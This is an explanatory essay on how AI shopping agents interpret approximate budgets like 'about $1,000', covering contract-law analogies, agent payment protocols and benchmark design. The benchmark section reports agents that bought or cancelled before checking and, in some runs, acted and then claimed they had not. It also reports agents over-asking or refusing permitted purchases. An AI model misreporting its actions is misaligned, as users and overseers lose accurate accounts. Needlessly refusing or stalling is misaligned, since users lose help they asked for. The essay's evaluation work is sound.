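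*Ireland v. Livingston* gives an AI agent less protection than it gave the agents in Mauritius, who would have waited many weeks for a reply from Liverpool. An AI agent can usually send a message in seconds, and the word "about" makes the ambiguity obvious. By Goff's standard, it will rarely have a good excuse for guessing on a large purchase. It has a better excuse if the user is asleep and an offer ends in an hour, but even then a user who never mentioned urgency may prefer missing the offer to overspending.

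A person who types "about $1,000" into a chat window hasn't agreed to the 10% rule in UCP 600. Under article 1, the ICC's rules apply only when the text of a credit says so, and the parties can change or exclude them. If an agent applied the 10% rule anyway, a laptop at $1,090 would be within its authority and one at $1,110 wouldn't. That limit would be slightly stricter than the shoppers' measured tolerance.

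Merchants' consent isn't always well informed either. An older version of the ICC's guidance on banking practice, reproduced in *Banking Related Links* (2013), warns that several articles, including 3 and 30, may have "unexpected results" for businesses that haven't studied them. It also makes the business that requests a credit bear the risk of any ambiguity in its instructions. This rule is easier to defend for a company that uses letters of credit regularly and can learn from a bad experience than for someone who buys a laptop every five years.

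A shopping service could put a 10% rule in its terms and conditions, but few users would read it. In the UK, as the judgment in *Philipp* notes, an unfair term in a bank's contract doesn't bind a consumer. Other consumer contracts get similar protection. A setting that the user turns on, such as "you may go up to 10% over without asking", would be nearly as convenient as a rule in the terms, and the user would know about it.

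Designers can still copy the way UCP 600 attaches each tolerance to one figure. If a host asks for "dinner for about 40 people, $1,000 in total", the agent has some freedom with the headcount but none with the money. For the lunch order, where the host gave no spending limit and meals cost $10 each, 43 meals seems a fair reading of "about 40" and adds only $30 to the bill. Ordering 46 without asking would be harder to justify, even if the agent thought 46 people might come.

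### How payment systems record permission

Payment systems designed for AI agents turn the user's permission into a record that a shop or bank can check. Google announced one in September 2025, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user approved. In the launch design, a purchase with the user present worked like this:

1. The user describes what they want, and the agent records the request as an intent mandate.
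2. The shop sends back a cart with the exact items and total price, and signs it as a commitment to sell on those terms.
3. The user checks the cart and signs it, which creates a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

A user who expects to be away can sign the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. The agent can then buy without asking the user again, as long as the cart meets those conditions.

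A budget of "about $1,000" causes little trouble if the user is present at the end, because they can accept or reject a total of, say, $1,058.40. If they are away, someone has to turn the phrase into an exact limit before the final price is known.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a comparable scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. It gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. The maximum is a whole number of cents, so an agent can't enter an approximate amount.

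Consumer products differ in when they ask for approval. OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask before consequential actions such as purchases. That November, Google introduced a checkout feature that tracks a product's price and asks the user to confirm the purchase when it reaches the price they set. The same month, Amazon gave its shopping assistant, Rufus, an option to buy automatically at the user's chosen price. Asking first protects a user who typed the wrong price, but they may miss a brief sale that automatic buying can catch. Companies revise these products often, but every version will need an exact amount to make a card payment.

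A signed limit can also misrepresent what the user wanted. Suppose the agent turns "about $1,000" into a limit of $1,130 and the user taps "approve" without noticing. The mandate now permits a $1,090 laptop, which the user may never have meant to allow. This could cost them money. Under the UK rules that the *Philipp* judgment describes, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, but the rules don't provide refunds for payments the customer authorised. The signed figure would make it harder for the user to argue that they hadn't authorised $1,090.

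English courts have traditionally read formal powers of attorney strictly and informal instructions more generously. A signed mandate is closer to a power of attorney, and a chat message is closer to an informal instruction. If the agent notices that the mandate allows more than the user's own words suggest, it should keep to the lower figure until the user confirms the higher one.

### Who should set the exact limit

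The user should set the limit, though the agent can suggest one. An agent that chooses the figure alone is deciding how much permission it has. A shop shouldn't set the limit because it would benefit from a higher one, and a developer shouldn't fix a percentage for everyone because they can't know which users have only $1,000 left. The agent could ask, "May I spend up to $1,000, including tax and delivery, without checking with you?" The user can then agree or type another amount.

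If the user doesn't answer, the agent should treat $1,000 as the most it can spend. This may look like the mistake shopping agents made when they read "around" as an upper limit and spent too little. Refusing a $1,003 laptop also seems pedantic, because "about" plainly leaves room for $3.

The spending limit doesn't have to restrict the search, though. The agent can still look at laptops up to $1,130, prefer those near $1,000 to the cheapest ones, and show the user the one at $1,003, but it needs the user's approval to buy it. The user will sometimes lose a good offer overnight while the agent waits for an answer, which is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping control of their money. Asking about tiny amounts would be tiresome, so users should also be able to set a standing margin, such as $5 over the stated amount on any purchase.

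The limit should apply to everything the user pays, including tax. If sales tax is 8%, an agent that checks only the listed price against a $1,000 limit could spend $1,080 and record that it had stayed within the limit.

The authorisation should also cover a fixed number of purchases. Otherwise, an agent that gets an error message at checkout and tries again could buy two laptops, each under $1,000. An expiry date helps too, because someone who could spare $1,000 in March may not be able to in June.

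### What to record and tell the user

The agent should save the user's exact words along with its interpretation of them. For a laptop, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Buy me a laptop for about $1,000" |
| Range assumed for the search | $830 to $1,130, including tax and delivery |
| Limit applied | $1,000 in total, for one laptop |
| Who set the limit | Default, because the user didn't answer |
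| Final amount | $992.52 ($919 plus 8% tax, free delivery) |

The range and the limit need separate entries. If the record showed only "$830 to $1,130", another agent picking up the task later could mistake $1,130 for the spending limit. The entry for who set the limit matters in a dispute, because a default is much weaker evidence of what the user wanted than a figure they typed.

The final amount should come from the shop's confirmation rather than the agent's estimate. If the total rises at checkout, for example because of a delivery charge, the agent should compare the new total with the limit before paying. If the total is over the limit, the agent should stop and ask the user, and never raise the limit to fit the price.

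After the purchase, the agent could write, "I bought the laptop for $992.52, including tax. You said about $1,000, so I looked at models up to $1,130 but didn't spend more than $1,000. One with a sharper screen would have cost $1,058.40. You can return this one until the 19th." The user can check the amount, see how the agent understood the request and still change their mind.

If the user replies that $1,058 would have been fine for the screen, the agent should still ask before exceeding the stated price on other purchases, because a user who would spend extra on a screen may not want to do so on a desk chair.

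## Testing whether an agent handles approximate numbers well

If a user asks for a laptop at "about $1,000" and is happy with one at $990, that is only weak evidence that the agent understood the request. The user may never find out that they would have preferred one at $1,060, and nobody else knows what price they had in mind. To test an agent, a developer needs cases in which the user's exact number is recorded but hidden from the agent.

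### Building the test

A basic version has five steps:

1. Choose a hidden value, such as the most a user would pay for a laptop or the day their flight lands.
2. Have a real person or a simulated user express it approximately, as in "about $1,000" or "I'm 90% sure it's Tuesday".
3. Give the agent a mock shop, a calendar and its other usual tools, and let it search, ask and buy.
4. Have the user answer any questions in line with the hidden value.
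5. Compare what the agent did with the best action for that value.

A simulated user's wording has to be something a person with the same hidden value would plausibly say. If a developer picks a limit of $1,180 at random and tells a simulated user to say "about $1,000", the case is unfair, because most people with that limit would say "about $1,200". The developer can instead give people a limit and let them write the request in their own words. Another option is to find shoppers who have written "about $1,000", ask each for the highest price they would accept, and use each answer in one case. This second method also preserves the differences in what people mean by the same phrase. Without those differences, an agent could pass by learning a fixed rule, such as adding 13% to the stated number if every hidden limit were 13% above it.

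Language models are a poor source of these values. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that they tend to interpret round prices too exactly. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, repeated answers from one model also varied very little, so a hundred simulated shoppers could name almost the same limit even though real shoppers' limits would vary.

When the hidden value is a fact, such as a flight date, the test should include some users who get it wrong. If users are always right, an agent that never checks the date gets full marks. If people who say they are "90%" sure are right 75% of the time, the date should be wrong in a quarter of the cases where the user says "90%".

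People should also review the finished test cases. Chen and colleagues had people audit 100 scenarios from TurnFlow, and 87 met all three quality standards. When about one case in eight falls short, a small difference between two agents' scores may mean little.

### Matched pairs

The test needs cases in which asking about the user's limit is useless, as well as cases in which it helps. If every case offered a laptop at $980 and a better one at $1,120, knowing the limit would always help. An agent that asked about every number would then do very well on the test, even though it would pester real users.

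*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%. One that holds back at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

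For approximate numbers, the developer can keep the request the same and change what the shop sells:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Buy me a laptop for about $1,000" | "Buy me a laptop for about $1,000" |
| Laptops for sale | The best one up to $1,130 costs $870 | A good one costs $980 and a better one $1,120 |
| Best behaviour | Buy it without asking about the limit | Ask about the limit, then buy |

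An agent can't pass both versions by reacting to the word "about", because it appears in both. Other pairs can vary the stakes, for example by making the laptop returnable in only one version. For the flight, one version could give the agent permission to read the inbox containing the ticket, and the other could give it no access to the ticket. The agent should look up the date in the first and ask the user to check the ticket in the second.

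*AGENTABSTAIN* accepts both refusals and questions. For approximate numbers, a developer should count refusals as failures in both versions, because an agent that refuses to buy any laptop for "about $1,000" doesn't help the user.

Scoring should use the purchase log as well as the agent's messages. Liu and colleagues found that in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, the agent acted and then reported that it had not. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Likewise, asking about the budget after buying the $1,120 laptop is too late.

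### Measuring the results

Suppose four people each ask an agent to buy a gift for "about $1,000", and each means the figure as a target.

| Ideal price | Acceptable range | Agent spent | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $900 to $1,100 | $880 | −$120 |
| $1,050 | $950 to $1,150 | $990 | −$60 |
| $980 | $850 to $1,050 | $1,010 | +$30 |
| $1,020 | $1,000 to $1,050 | $970 | −$50 |

Two of the four results, or 50%, are within the user's range. The average signed error is −$50, so this agent tends to spend too little, which the percentage alone doesn't show. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so the developer should also report the average size of the errors, here $65. If the user gave a limit, only spending above it counts as an error.

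Regret measures how much the mistakes matter to the user. In the earlier two-laptop example, buying the $980 laptop for someone who could have afforded the $1,120 one has a regret of 60 points. If 40% of users can afford the better laptop and each question takes 10 points from the user, three agents would lose the following on average:

| Agent | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
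| Never asks, buys the $980 laptop in version 2 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Always asks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks only in version 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Without version 1, the agent that always asks would tie with the agent that asks only when it helps.

The developer should also report how often the agent asks when the answer could improve the purchase enough to justify the question, and how often it asks when it couldn't, because a single overall rate doesn't separate the two. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, reports that methods with similar rates of asking about incomplete instructions could differ substantially in how accurately they judged whether to ask. Its own agent asked about 86% of the incomplete instructions and made the right decision in 84% of all cases.

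An agent can also ask at the right time but about the wrong thing. In version 2, asking which colour the user likes doesn't tell the agent whether they can afford the better screen. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant information. So a question should count as useful only if it is about the missing number or something else that would settle the same choice.

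The last measure is consistency across wordings. People treat "about", "around" and "roughly" almost identically, so swapping one for another should rarely change the purchase. The developer first has to repeat the same wording several times to see how often the purchase changes anyway. If an agent picks the same laptop in 90% of identical runs, 88% agreement across wordings is not a concern.

The test also needs wordings that should change the result, such as "$1,000 at the very most", because an agent that ignored the wording would be perfectly consistent. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how Claude Haiku turned vague words of degree into numerical changes to a system. The model's changes reflected broad differences in strength between the words but not finer ones, and when it could see the current settings, they affected its answer more than the choice of word did. The study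 covered one model in one setting, but a shopping agent could similarly give more weight to the first few prices it sees than to the user's words.

### Scoring a range

Sometimes an agent states a range itself. Suppose it forecasts the bill for a dinner for about 40 people at about $25 each, and claims an 80% chance that the bill will fall inside its range. Counting how often such ranges contain the bill isn't enough, because a range of $0 to $10,000 would nearly always succeed. The interval score, a standard rule in statistics, penalises width as well as misses:

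score = width + (2/a) × distance by which the true value misses the range

Here 1 − a is the claimed coverage, and lower scores are better. At 80% coverage, a is 0.2, so each dollar of miss adds 10 points. If the bill comes to $1,180, two possible forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 to $1,100 | 200 | 80 | 200 + 10 × 80 = 1,000 |
| $800 to $1,250 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

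The wider forecast scores better this time. If the bill had been $1,040, the narrower one would have scored better, 200 to 450. One dinner is therefore weak evidence about the agent, and the developer needs the average score over many dinners.

The rule gives the agent no reason to exaggerate or understate its confidence. Raising the top of the range by $1 adds 1 point for width but saves 10 points if the bill is above the new top, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of a higher bill is above 10%. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side, giving 80% coverage.

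Because the score is in dollars, a few expensive events can dominate the average. Dividing each score by the amount the user stated avoids that. The developer should also report the share of bills that fall inside the range, since users can understand it more easily. If an agent's 80% ranges are accurate, usually between 72 and 88 bills out of 100 independent forecasts will fall inside them.

### Testing the response to stated confidence

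"I'm 90% sure" should carry more weight if people who say it have usually been right. To test this, the developer can give the agent the same request with different track records. In the earlier example, the user is 90% sure of Tuesday, but a calendar entry that is 80% reliable puts the flight on Wednesday. If the agent also sees records of many past claims, half of them true overall, its answers should be close to these:

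| Past "90%" claims that were true | Odds multiplied by | Probability of Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 9 | 69% |
| 75 of 100 | 3 | 43% |
| 50 of 100 | 1 | 20% |

An agent that reports the same probability each time isn't using the records. If the agent has to book one hotel night without checking, it should also switch from Tuesday with the first record to Wednesday with the other two. The developer shouldn't insist on exactly 43%, because the user may have rounded the "90%".

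The records should list individual claims and outcomes. A summary such as "this user is often wrong" would test only whether the agent responds to a hint. One useful control is to change an irrelevant detail, such as the user's name, to see how much the answers vary anyway. Another is to replace the travel records with the user's football predictions, which the agent should rely on less.

Few individual users will have a hundred recorded claims. If someone's 90% claims are right 90% of the time, there is still about a one in four chance that they get eight or fewer right in a set of ten. With a record that short, a good agent should adjust only slightly, and the scoring should allow for that.

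### What existing tests have found

ComboShoppingBench, the shopping test from Li and colleagues, includes budgets "around" some amount, which agents often treated as upper limits. Most other tests of when agents ask questions cover missing or ambiguous information more generally. None of the eight scenarios in *AGENTABSTAIN* is about approximate numbers, though some are close.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, which got an average of 46% of the pairs right. The best were Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). Agents usually did better when they should act (81%) than when they should hold back (59%). Gemini was better at acting and Opus at holding back, a difference the combined score doesn't show.

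The scenario most like the flight example involves conflicting evidence, such as a calendar and an airline giving different dates. It was the hardest of the eight scenarios, with an average score of 28% and a best score of 40%. When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. Agents also held back no more reliably before an action that would change something, such as sending an email, than when they were only writing a report. The tested models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

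*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations that began with an ambiguous request. Approximate numbers aren't among its twelve types of ambiguity, but some of its simulated users answer precisely while others are vague, contradict themselves or refuse to say more, as shoppers might.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon, especially as a conversation gets longer, but their results by type of user are more mixed. After a vague reply, the ten models correctly asked again 77% of the time on average. They went ahead only 66% of the time after a precise reply and 44% after a refusal to answer, so many models asked too much after the user had replied. A shopper who answers a question about price with "just pick one" would be annoyed by another question about price.

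The decline over longer conversations is also hard to interpret. Each model's second-turn score is within a point of the product of its first-turn score and its average score across the six types of user, as if a conversation counted as correct only when both decisions were right. Scores calculated that way fall as conversations get longer, even if the model's judgment stays the same.

Other tests suggest that the most common mistake depends on the model. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and used a language model to classify the agents' questions. Among runs where the agent asked at least one question, this classifier flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% and Gemini models for asking too little in 31%. Li, Wu and Meng found that some models they had prompted but not trained further asked about every request. HiL-Bench, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes,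 penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask for help.

Researchers have also adapted τ-bench, the customer-service test, to study agents that ask questions. Deng and colleagues added their question-asking model to five agents and reported a 3.7% improvement in success, with only 0.3 extra steps per task on average. But τ-bench checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up in one expected state. A test of "about $1,000" needs to accept several purchases and score some higher than others.

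### Whose tolerance the test uses

In ComboShoppingBench, Li and colleagues accept payments within 15% of the stated amount, although the 35 people they surveyed had median tolerances of 17% below and 13% above. For "around 1,000 yuan", a payment of 1,140 therefore passes even though the median upper limit is 1,130, and a payment of 840 fails even though the median lower limit is 830. These medians are uncertain because only 35 people answered. If their answers are sorted by size, the median of the wider population could plausibly be anywhere between the 12th and the 24th.

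The range also depends on a price the agent can't see. Li and colleagues start from the price of a basket they know to be available, then round it to get the number in the request. Baskets priced at 1,000 and 1,010 yuan both lead to a request for "around 1,000", but the accepted range is 850 to 1,150 for the first and 850 to 1,200 for the second, because the formula rounds the ends outwards to multiples of 50. An agent that spends 1,180 yuan would therefore fail the first task and pass the second.

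The best remedy is to ask more people, in the situation the test is about, and to give each simulated user one real person's range. The wording of the question also matters, because "Would you be happy to pay $1,130?" is closer to what a shopping agent needs to know than "Is $1,130 still about $1,000?" If a developer has to use the same range for every simulated user, they can score the same purchases with several different ranges, such as 15% each way and the original 17% and 13%. If the ranking of the agents changes with the range, the test can't support a claim about which agent is better.

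### Simulated users

A simulated user with a limit of $1,130 in its instructions will often answer a question about price with "$1,130, including tax", while a person is more likely to say "a bit over a thousand, I guess". Testing with simulated users therefore makes asking questions look more useful than it is. In the two-laptop example, asking loses most of its value once one answer in five is wrong.

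*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent completed 64% of tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated users. Simulated users put more information into each message and objected less when things went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of turns by GPT-4o, one of the simulated users.

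Simulation can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose shopping tasks by how often an agent had completed them with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks it had completed three times out of five in simulation, and with 31% on tasks it had failed all five times. Part of the gap between 0% and 31% is probably luck, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

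An agent's test results also depend on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39% against 51%), and simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group. A test with only one simulated user could miss these differences.

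Some simulated users give the answer before the agent asks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that volunteers its phone number, which removes the step the task was meant to test, and recommends scoring the simulated user separately from the agent. *When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this by using a simulated user that reveals only what the agent explicitly asks for. But some real users volunteer their budget, so a developer should test with both kinds of simulated user.

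Telling a model to act more like a person isn't a dependable fix. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. It is safer to have fixed rules decide what the simulated user reveals. TurnFlow uses rules to decide how the user should respond and a language model only to word the response. For a price limit, the rules could select from replies that real people gave to the same question, including "about $1,100", "not sure" and "just pick one". An automatic search of the transcripts can then catch any case in which the simulated user revealed the exact limit too early.

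Simulated users may still be good enough to compare agents. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that in an earlier study, simulated users based on profiles of individual people ranked assistants much as real people did. That study covered only maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to check whether the ranking holds.

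People in such studies usually play a role, so someone given a $1,130 limit isn't risking their own money. For a shopping agent, the developer could give participants a real budget and let a few of them, chosen at random, keep the laptop the agent picked and any money left over. Their own preferences would then be the hidden values, which the developer would have to record separately, for example by asking which of several laptops each person would buy. Half the participants could answer after talking to the agent, because thinking about exact prices beforehand may make people state their budgets more precisely than usual.

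### Near misses

If a test accepts purchases from $850 to $1,150, a purchase at $1,150 passes and one at $1,151 fails, although hardly any buyer would care about the extra dollar. An agent that spends $1,151 also gets the same score as one that spends $3,000. If an agent's purchases often fall near a limit, moving that limit slightly can change its pass rate a lot.

People's judgments of success can differ widely from a pass-or-fail score. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said yes in 71% of the cases that τ-bench scored as failures, and no or only partly in 33% of those it scored as successes. They weren't always better placed to judge, because a customer may be satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order. Users can judge a price more easily, because they can see what they paid and know whether they mind.

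A graded score avoids a sharp cutoff between passing and failing. If 90% of surveyed shoppers would accept $1,060 and 50% would accept $1,130, the agent can earn 0.9 for the first purchase and 0.5 for the second. If the test has a hidden value for each user, regret can also serve as a graded score, provided the points fall gradually as the price moves away from what the user wanted. The developer can still publish the pass rate, as long as the average size of the misses appears next to it.

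Some limits are exact, and the scoring should treat them that way. If the user has exactly $1,000 on a prepaid card, a payment of $1,001 will fail, so the penalty for going over by a dollar should match the harm a failed payment would do to the user.
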